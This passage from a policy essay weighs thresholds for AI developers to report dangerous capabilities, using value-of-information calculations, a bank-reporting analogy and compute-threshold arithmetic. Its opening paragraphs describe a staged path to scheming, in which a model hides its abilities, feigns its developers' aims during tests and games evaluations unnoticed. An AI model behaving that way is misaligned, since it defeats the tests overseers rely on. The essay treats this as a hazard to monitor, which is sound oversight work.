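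They arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the earliest zones, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later, it can work out that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs. Next, it can recognize that it is less likely to succeed if people discover those goals. Closer to the red line, it can hide its abilities or pretend to share its developers' aims during tests, and eventually it can do so under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

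The developer would report each precursory capability on first detecting it, before releasing the model. Pistillo and Stix consider even the EU's two-week deadline for notifying a high-impact capability too slow. They propose sending the reports to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, partly because most of them have no regulatory powers, so companies would have less to fear from being candid. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model moved towards the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would warn their counterparts abroad.

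The scheming example is a good argument for reporting early, when the model has only the earlier skills, which are easier to detect. A developer that waits for the final capability may never detect it, because a model that can game evaluations can defeat the tests that would have triggered the report.

However, the same example shows how a threshold can be too low. Many ordinary models can achieve goals in some sense, and an institute would learn almost nothing from a report that one more of them can. A workable rule would have to start somewhere in the middle zones, and someone would have to decide where. The method also requires people to know the path to harm well enough to list its steps, so it is of little use for a hazard whose path is still unknown.

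Hastings-Woodhouse partly avoids this problem by combining three triggers. Technical teams would report every quarter or so, whenever the scale of training had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The first two would produce a report even if a new capability was unlisted. She would put the threshold for reporting a capability below the level of risk that would halt development, with a "significant buffer" between them, and set it "very conservatively" while the science of testing models is still young. Her recommendation concerns reports inside a single government project, though. Reporting to a regulator costs companies more, so her conclusion applies to company reporting only if the law keeps those costs down.

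The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced in June, would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain capabilities to the Commerce Department, even if no one had been harmed. The period would start when the developer knew of the capability or reasonably believed it existed. Developers would have to report capabilities that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or the development of biological and other weapons. They would also have to report evidence that a model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research, if they have reason to expect serious consequences for security or public safety. Some near misses would be reportable too. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed the bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

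If Commerce had designated Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would probably have had to report the model's cyber abilities within a week of recognising them. The research provision might have applied too, since a model could "materially accelerate" AI research while falling well short of Anthropic's own threshold for speeding it up.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the bill because he thinks the government needs a "reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous abilities, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. However, the bill mostly covers hazards that people can already name. The Secretary of Commerce would have to add an unfamiliar hazard by rulemaking, and would first have to learn about it some other way.

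### The rule for a single decision

Supporters of early reporting tend to conflate the claim that a report helps somebody prevent the harm in question with the claim that it provides information people can use later. A simple calculation shows that only the second claim gives a reason to treat poorly understood hazards differently.

Take a single case, such as an odd test result. Let *p* be the probability that it leads to harm, *L* the loss if it does, *q* the share of that loss which a report would avert, and *c* the full cost of making and handling the report. If nothing later depends on the report, it is worth making when

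*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The threshold is therefore a probability of *c* / (*q* × *L*). Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss would be $100 million, a report would avert a tenth of it, and the report costs $150,000, including everyone's time. The threshold is then 1.5 per cent. A case with a 1 per cent chance of harm falls below it, because the report would save only $100,000 on average.

Now suppose that, instead of being known to be 1 per cent, the chance of harm is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. The report would save nothing in the first case and $200,000 in the second, which still averages $100,000. Only the average of the possible values of *p* affects the calculation, not their spread, so uncertainty about the probability does not by itself lower the threshold.

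Uncertainty about the size of the loss works the same way, but it often changes the expected loss. If the loss would probably be $10 million but has a 1% chance of being $10 billion, the expected loss is about $110 million. The threshold falls because the expected loss is higher, and it would fall just as far for an established risk with the same expected loss.

Poor understanding of a hazard can even raise the threshold for reporting it. A report may go unused if nobody understands how the harm happens well enough to act on the warning, and *q* will then be small. If a report would avert 1 per cent of the loss in the example instead of 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 1.5 to 15 per cent. For a single decision, then, there is some case for ignoring strange results that nobody can interpret.

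### How learning lowers the threshold

The calculation changes if the authority will face similar cases later and can learn from earlier ones. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The average estimate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the sum *a* + *b* measures how much evidence the estimate rests on. Each new harmful case adds one to *a*, and each new harmless case adds one to *b*.

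Two invented hazards each have an estimated 1 per cent chance of harm per case. The first estimate is Beta(20, 1980), roughly equivalent to having watched 2,000 cases and seen 20 cause harm. The second is Beta(0.2, 19.8), equivalent to evidence from only 20 cases. The second hazard's true rate is probably well below 1 per cent, but there is about a one in 20 chance that it is above 5 per cent.

| Illustrative estimate of harm per case | Established risk, Beta(20, 1980) | Poorly understood hazard, Beta(0.2, 19.8) |
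|---|---|---|
| Before any new reports | 1% | 1% |
| After one confirmed harmful case | about 1.05% | about 5.7% |
| After twenty clean reports instead | about 0.99% | 0.5% |

One harmful case raises the estimate for the well-understood hazard only slightly, from 20 in 2,000 to 21 in 2,001. The same case raises the estimate for the poorly understood hazard almost sixfold, from 0.2 in 20 to 1.2 in 21. Twenty clean reports would halve the estimate for the poorly understood hazard and barely change the other. The rule for a single decision treats the two hazards the same, but we learn far more from a report about the poorly understood one.

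A changed estimate is worth money only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose the authority must later decide whether to require a $30 million safeguard that would prevent all harm in the next ten cases, where harm in any one case would cause the same $100 million loss. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of harm in each case is above 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, the authority would not require it for either hazard.

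One confirmed harmful case would change that decision for the poorly understood hazard. It would raise the estimate to 5.7 per cent, at which the safeguard would prevent about $57 million of expected loss, a net gain of $27 million. The next case has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, so learning its outcome is worth about $270,000 in advance. For the established risk, it would take 42 harmful cases in a row to push the estimate above 3 per cent, so the next report is worth essentially nothing to this decision.

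This expected improvement in later decisions is called the value of information. Writing it as *V*, the full rule is to report when

*p* × *q* × *L* + *V* > *c*

With the figures above, a report on the poorly understood hazard is worth about $370,000 and costs $150,000, so the developer should make it. A report on the established risk also costs $150,000 but is still worth only $100,000. The average probability and the loss are the same for both, so the whole difference in value comes from learning.

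The calculation also shows that the case for the lower threshold weakens as reports accumulate. Each new report changes the second estimate less, and eventually that estimate rests on as much evidence as the first.

The Beta model assumes that every case has the same chance of harm. Developers replace their AI systems every few months, so 20 clean reports about last year's system are weaker evidence about this year's than the table implies.

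### When the argument fails

Reports are only useful if someone analyses them. Kolt and colleagues want the recipients to have technical skill, good security, independence and the authority to respond, but acknowledge that governments will need time and talent to build this combination. The federal government announced a reporting duty before it had a way to receive the reports. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

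Reports are also of little use if no later decision depends on them. In the example, a safeguard that cost $60 million would pay for itself only above 6 per cent, so one harmful case would not have been enough to justify it. Legal protections can also make reports less useful. Moran's bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer that filed it or take enforcement action against it, and would keep the report out of court. Companies would then have less reason to hide things, but officials would have fewer ways to use what they learned. The bill would still let agencies use reports to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety, but this exception is broad enough that a cautious company might not feel very protected.

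Learning something from a report also has no value if the authority would have found it out anyway. Officials will notice a large public disaster without a confidential report, although they may still need one to discover that a model was involved. Early reporting is most useful for information that would otherwise stay inside the company.

Selective reporting does more damage than silence. Suppose a developer sees 21 cases, one of them harmful, and reports only the 20 clean ones. For the poorly understood hazard, the authority will estimate a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, when the full record would give 2.9 per cent. For the established risk, the same omission lowers the estimate from 1.04 to 0.99 per cent. Because there is so little other evidence about a poorly understood hazard, a report on it is informative if honest and misleading if selective.

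The bias can come from the law as well as from the company. If developers must report only harmful cases, an authority that knows about one harmful case but not the 20 harmless ones will put the chance of harm at 5.7 per cent, about twice what the full record supports. The authority needs to know the total number of cases, which is a reason to combine event reports with regular summaries that count tests and deployments, including uneventful ones. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report, penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting, and using independent auditors to detect it.

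A report may also cost more than $150,000, or the cost may grow when an authority receives too many reports. Opponents of low thresholds emphasize these two possibilities most.

### The precautionary principle

People sometimes defend early reporting with the precautionary principle, which is a separate argument. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The principle is about preventing harm, and it would apply even if nobody expected to learn more.

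In the example, someone who reasons from precaution might require the safeguard immediately because there is one chance in 20 that the poorly understood hazard is worse than 5 per cent. Someone who reasons from the value of information would use the average of 1 per cent, decline to require the safeguard for now, and pay for reports that could show whether that was a mistake. They might even welcome a release to a few careful users because it would produce evidence, while a strict believer in precaution could oppose any release.

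Critics of precaution in AI policy can accept earlier reporting as a way to learn about poorly understood hazards. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who argue against applying the precautionary principle to AI because there are no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level systems. If they are right, officials have poor grounds for acting on any particular probability, but the lack of data is still a reason to start collecting some.

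The argument from learning is weaker when the first harmful incident could be catastrophic and irreversible, because there may be no later decisions in which to use what people learned from it. Reports of precursors could still help if people knew which precursors to look for. Otherwise, the argument for acting early has to rest on the size of the expected loss or on precaution itself.

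## The case for reporting only severe and established risks

Several critics of broad reporting duties accept that governments know too little about AI hazards. But they doubt that a legal duty to report poorly understood hazards would help, and fear it could leave officials knowing less. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford University paper, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues support an official reporting system but warn that broad or ambiguous requirements could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and invite voluntary reports of lesser harms.

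*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the source of the "trust but verify" approach, also recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms because this makes reports more consistent and complete. People who want more evidence can therefore still prefer a high threshold. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

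### A duty that companies can obey

A company has to be able to tell in advance what it must report, and a regulator has to be able to prove that it failed to report it. Both are possible when the event is a death or the theft of model weights, but not when the law requires a report of any behaviour that may point to a serious hazard. Language models often behave oddly, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same test record meant anything. If harm followed months later, the company's failure to report would look like a breach even if nobody could have known at the time that the behaviour was a warning.

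A list of observable events, like the one in New York's abandoned definition, removes much of this difficulty. However, no list can include kinds of events nobody has thought of, and adding a general clause to cover them brings the vagueness back. The objection is a strong argument against fining companies for missing something unforeseeable, but not against a longer list.

### How too many reports destroy information

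American banks have both precise and vague reporting duties. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so criminals split large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it considers a transaction suspicious. The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn the rule and work around it. AI developers might also work around a precise threshold, which is a weakness of the narrow position, but the vague duty caused a problem too.

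*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how more reports can mean less information. In the model, a bank pays to check a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to file a report. A report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed one and chooses its investigations accordingly. The bank is fined if investigators later prove that a transaction it didn't report was laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

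Suppose the check finds nothing suspicious. Let *b* be the remaining probability that the transaction is laundering, *i* the chance that investigators would uncover it without a report, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of filing. The bank will report the transaction anyway if

*b* × *i* × *F* > *c*

A fine above *c* / (*b* × *i*) therefore makes the bank report everything. The government then learns nothing from a report, because every customer has one. A fine can also be too low, in which case the bank saves money by not checking at all. The lowest fine that keeps it checking is

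(*m* + *s* × *c*) / (*a* × *d* × *i*)

where *m* is the cost of a check, *s* the share of transactions that look suspicious, *a* the share that really are laundering, and *d* the probability that a check gives the right answer.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of transactions are laundering, a check costs $10, a report costs $50, and investigators would uncover a tenth of unreported laundering. If checks are right 90 per cent of the time, any fine between about $17,000 and $446,000 leads the bank to check its transactions and report only those the checks flag. It then reports about 11 per cent of transactions, and 8.3 per cent of those are laundering. With a higher fine, it reports everything, and only 1 per cent of its reports concern laundering. Investigators with time to follow up 100 reports would find about eight launderers under the lower fine and one under the higher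 fine.

| How often the check is right | Lowest fine that keeps the bank checking | Highest fine before it reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $17,000 | $446,000 |
| 60% | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| 54% | $61,000 | $59,000 |

As the check gets less accurate, the range of workable fines shrinks. At 54 per cent accuracy, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank check also makes it report everything. Takáts was not writing about AI, but a developer looking at a strange test result has a similarly inaccurate check. This gives critics a reason to treat poorly understood hazards differently from established risks. Information is most valuable for poorly understood hazards, but developers are also least able to tell which of these cases are worth reporting.

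Takáts also concludes that fines for failing to report should fall as the harm from the crime grows. An authority investigates a more serious crime more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report it is already more likely to be fined. A legislature worried about catastrophe would probably raise the fines instead.

### What happened to the bank reports

The article's first draft, Takáts (2006), compares the model with American data. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, imposed fines for missed reports of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed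 roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they had grounds for suspicion.

These trends fit the model but don't prove it. Law enforcement changed in many other ways after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts calls his evidence scattered.

Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a report from FinCEN's files, but in 88.6 per cent the main suspect had at least one report on file. Investigators seem to use the reports more to research suspects they already have than to find new ones. Even the second figure may overstate how useful the reports are, because when institutions file millions of them, many suspects will have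 one for unrelated reasons.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the total number of filings with an estimate of the IRS investigations they started. The comparison is unfair because 21.5 million of those filings were cash reports, which banks file automatically above $10,000, so they are not evidence of defensive filing. The IRS is also only one of hundreds of agencies that can search the files. The estimate of 275 is slightly too low as well, since 11.7 per cent of the 2,631 investigations Anthony assumes is about 308.

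Even a clear threshold for automatic reporting can produce many useless reports if nobody updates it. The $10,000 threshold for US cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO also found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports.

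Research from Italy is more favourable to reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the years after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement. They conclude that banks probably over-reported, but they also infer that banks missed fewer real cases and that deterrence improved. They also note that over-reporting fell and quality rose in the Netherlands. Vague duties therefore create a real risk of over-reporting but do not make it inevitable, and some false alarms may be acceptable if fewer real cases are missed.

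### Would AI developers cry wolf?

About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. When the Commerce Department proposed its AI reporting rule in September 2024, it expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, according to the Federal Register (2024). An authority can talk to 15 companies directly, which weakens Takáts's assumption that the government sees only whether a report exists. Developers can also keep their test logs, so an inspector could later check what the developers knew.

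The number of reports per company is harder to predict. Each developer sees many odd results, and software can now write them up. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in banks' suspicious activity reports, with more noise than usable intelligence. AI developers have better access to such agents than any bank, so they could produce a similar surge.

Supporters of early reporting often propose a short first notice, with details to follow. This makes each report easier, but in Takáts's model it also encourages over-reporting. If the cost of a report in the example falls from $50 to $5, and checks are right 90 per cent of the time, the highest workable fine falls from $446,000 to about $45,000. A $100,000 fine, which produced selective reports at the higher cost, would then make the bank report everything. A law that allows short notices therefore also needs lower penalties.

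Promising not to punish companies for good-faith reports is not enough. Banks already face no penalty for reporting innocent customers, which is part of the reason they over-report. The protection has to cover a company that examined an event, reasonably decided not to report it and recorded its reasons. Takáts suggests something close to this, a period in which supervisors would not fine banks with good reporting records. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, but that would suit AI badly because it would discourage the early warnings that a low threshold is meant to produce.

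Removing fines for honest misjudgement would answer most of the crying wolf objection, but it would also bring the duty much closer to voluntary reporting. Some defensive filing might continue even without the fines. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes such filing mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners.

### Who reads the reports

Few officials can interpret a strange result from a frontier model. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a 2024 budget of $10 million, while Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon. They add that most state legislatures lack dedicated technical advisers. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," said an IRS investigator quoted by Mondaq, describing an overloaded team.

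If each of 15 companies sent the authority one report a week, and each report took an analyst two days, the authority would need about seven analysts. If each company sent ten reports a week, it would need about 70, whose salaries and equipment would probably exhaust a $10 million budget. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the authority could afford a modestly lower threshold but not an open-ended one.

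Good design can save some of this time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that details that are hard to assess at first, such as the number of users harmed, be optional or left for a follow-up. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, which would let analysts deal with emergencies first.

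Analysts also need time to reply to the reports they receive. According to MeriTalk, law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a bank's report was useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports help. AI developers reporting a poorly understood hazard would need this feedback even more than banks do, because they would be guessing at what the authority wants. The shortage of analysts remains a strong objection wherever legislators require reporting without paying for the staff.

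### A store of dangerous information

A collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would attract spies and criminals. In its Federal Register notice, Commerce called the test results and security details it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store them. Under the proposed rule, companies would still have emailed their quarterly notices, although the bureau would have prescribed a separate form for the detailed answers.

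Confidentiality rules only partly answer this objection. The Defense Production Act would have barred officials from publishing the answers in most circumstances. Like the state exemptions from public records laws, that rule keeps a report from journalists and competitors but does not prevent theft.

A safer system would have developers notify the authority that a finding exists and what kind of hazard it concerns, but keep the details themselves and let cleared officials read them on site. The government would then hold less information that could leak, but it would find it harder to compare findings across companies. Poor understanding of the hazards makes this trade-off worse, because nobody can be sure which details of an unfamiliar capability are safe to write down. Developers already hold the same information, so the added danger depends on how well the government protects its copy.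 The objection therefore applies mainly to a central archive of technical details and much less to short notices.

### What reporting costs developers

The Commerce Department estimated that complying with its rule would take the covered companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year. At an assumed $300 an hour, they would spend a total of $1.5 million a year.

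The estimate, which is the best official figure, covers the time needed to answer the survey. It excludes the cost of monitoring for strange behaviour, the cost of any leak of company secrets, and the risk that companies will test less to avoid awkward results. It also leaves out models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Commerce planned to cover in a separate survey and whose developers are already subject to a lower compute threshold.

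A fixed reporting workload is hardest on small developers. About 333 hours is trivial for a company with thousands of staff but a serious distraction for one with 20. The Commerce Department expected no significant effect on small businesses because they rarely have enough computing power to reach 10^26 operations. The objection therefore applies mainly to lowering the compute threshold, not the severity or evidence thresholds.

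Reason Foundation has a different objection to SB 53, which makes large developers file regular risk summaries even when nothing has changed. It fears that these summaries will become a formality that hides real risks, and that legislators may then turn to heavier regulation. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, a company with nothing new to report could say so in a short message, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row. A message saying only "no change" would leave out the number of uneventful tests, but the company could add that in one line. Reason's objection is to how the reporting is designed, so it gives no reason to raise the threshold.

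### Voluntary reports below the mandatory line

As an alternative, the critics propose a voluntary tier below the mandatory one. Companies wouldn't be fined for not reporting under it, so they would have no reason to report everything, and the law wouldn't have to define hazards that nobody understands. The California report proposes combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and notes that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA already accepts both kinds through one portal.

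Voluntary reporting works best when the body receiving the reports cannot punish the companies that send them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few are intended both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, so Wei and Heim suggest each goal may need its own system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes protection from liability, or credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses.

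But the companies that know most about a new hazard have the least reason to volunteer information about it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) calls this "detection asymmetry" and treats it as an argument for mandatory reporting. Users can report what a released model does, but they know nothing about unreleased ones. A developer that reports a worrying result also risks its reputation, a risk its rivals can avoid by staying silent. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be selective, which does the most damage when a hazard is poorly understood.

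A mandatory report could avoid some of these problems if the law fixed the number of findings in it. For example, a developer might have to describe the five test results it found hardest to explain each quarter, and face a fine for lying or failing to report, but not for choosing the wrong five. The developer could not overwhelm the authority with findings, and it would have to use its own knowledge to judge which ones mattered most. Banks stop providing that judgment when they report everything. The law would not need to define unfamiliar hazards in advance. A dishonest developer could still omit its worst result, so the authority would need some power to inspect test records.

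## Setting a threshold from training compute

Developers can use a short formula to work out whether a model will cross the American or European compute threshold.

### The calculation

A language model learns from text that its developer has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. The total is therefore

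training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, gives the same figure. This total is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 38% of the American states' threshold of 10^26. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and the states' threshold after about 41 trillion.

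Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count toward training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, but each token passes through only 40 billion of them. The training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Using all 600 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model in the EU's stricter tier.

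People also differ in what they count as training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad range of text. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by AI. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a model near a threshold has crossed it.

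Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute without knowing how many parameters or tokens it has. Companies increasingly withhold both numbers for the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In such cases Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold; the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch's range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it is unclear whether the model exceeds the states' threshold.

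### Compute as a first filter

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but should not treat it as a measure of danger in itself. Models trained with more compute are more capable on average, and he expects more capable models to pose greater risks, but most of his reasons are practical.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so an authority can ask about security before there are any weights to steal. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, while benchmarks go out of date.

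Heim thinks developers would find a compute threshold hard to evade. A company could lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. A high threshold also mostly affects rich companies and spares universities and start-ups, because ten times as many operations cost about ten times as much.

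Finally, a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's model. This gives only a rough estimate of training compute, because chips rarely run at full speed. In 2023 a Chinese team trained a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B on 768 Nvidia A100 chips for 163 days. At their rated maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The formula, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, gives 6 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. A cloud provider could use the higher figure to decide which customers to question, but not to prove that a customer had crossed a threshold.

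Unlike a capability threshold, a compute threshold can cover a model before anyone has identified which capabilities to worry about. This is a further advantage for poorly understood hazards, though Heim does not emphasise it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the European Commission defending its threshold on the grounds that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". By that reasoning, unfamiliar models should face a stricter duty, although the Act does not set its tiers that way.

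If the reason for the threshold is that few people have experience with models this large, that reason gets weaker with time. In 2023, few people had worked with a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By late 2026, researchers had studied several such models for years.

### What compute misses

Cohere, which develops language models, accepts that compute is easy to measure but doubts that it indicates risk. Its paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, and disputes the assumptions that more compute means more capability and that more capability means more risk.

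Cohere argues against the first by pointing to cleaner data, better model designs and improvements made after the main training. It gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, does better than Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

This example is less damaging than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is a large reduction but much less than the difference in size suggests.

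Compute also predicts a model's average error better than its particular abilities. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, average error falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps reflect tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, nobody can set a compute threshold just below the point where a particular dangerous skill appears.

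Cohere notes that a model's danger depends on its training data, on safety work and on how people use it, as well as on its capability. It considers compute a worse basis for a threshold than measures such as low birth weight, which doctors have good evidence to link directly to harm. This objection is weaker against a reporting threshold than against a licensing one, since one purpose of the reports is to supply the missing evidence about data, safeguards and use.

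Cohere also complained in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in law. Epoch AI's estimates contradict this for the EU. It estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold.

### Distillation and reasoning

Since 2024, the stronger objections have been based on changes in how developers build models. Maldonado mentions distillation, in which a small model learns much of a larger model's behaviour using a fraction of the compute.

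Suppose a developer uses a 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on that text. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^23 operations. The EU counts both, so its total is almost 18 times the training compute alone, but still less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendment removed that coverage.

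Distillation at least requires a larger model to copy. If that model was above the threshold, its developer has already had to report on it, and the authority may know something about what the smaller model can do. The gap is more serious when one company distils another's model, because the company doing the distilling may never have crossed any threshold.

Reasoning models are harder to cover with a training threshold because they work through a problem at length before answering, so much of their computing takes place after training. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. None of these operations count towards the threshold. The same model could become better at finding software flaws, for example, because a customer paid for more reasoning time.

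Many reasoning models would still have to be reported, since developers usually build them on large models. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 exceeded 10^25 operations, although it cannot estimate their totals. It thinks the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably did not. These would be covered too if the threshold applied to all of a developer's models once any one of them had crossed it.

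### The effect of greater efficiency

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that these improvements were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. The table applies this rate and two faster ones to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

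| Operations needed | 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Time until it falls below 10^25 | 30 months | 25 months | 15 months |

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce the capability after three years with about 4 × 10^24 operations. If it improves sixfold each year, the developer would need only about 5 × 10^23, less than Meta used for Llama-3 8B. In either case, the new model would be below both the EU and state thresholds.

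Nobody knows the right rate for a dangerous capability. The nine-month figure comes from image classification and language models in general, and progress on a particular skill could be much faster or slower. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, so they do not measure training efficiency, but the wide range is a reason not to apply one average to every skill.

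Heim says it is not obvious that a threshold needs to fall every year as methods improve. The leading developers also benefit from better methods, and they combine them with more compute, so the first model to show a new ability will probably still be one of the largest. By the time smaller developers can reproduce that ability, governments and software companies may have had a couple of years to study the danger and prepare defences.

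This argument is most persuasive for poorly understood hazards. A fixed compute threshold usually catches the first model with an unfamiliar ability but often misses later models that copy the ability with less compute. If the authority learns enough from the first report, it loses less information by missing the copies, although missing them may lead to just as much harm. The argument fails if a small model is the first to show a dangerous skill, perhaps because its developer trained it on unusual data.

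### How many models a threshold covers

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, as companies spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found two models trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024. Another 94 probably exceeded that level.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds now in law. They used Epoch's database of notable models to project how each year's releases would be spread across different amounts of compute. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 operations (90 per cent range 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold and between 45 and 148 above the higher one.

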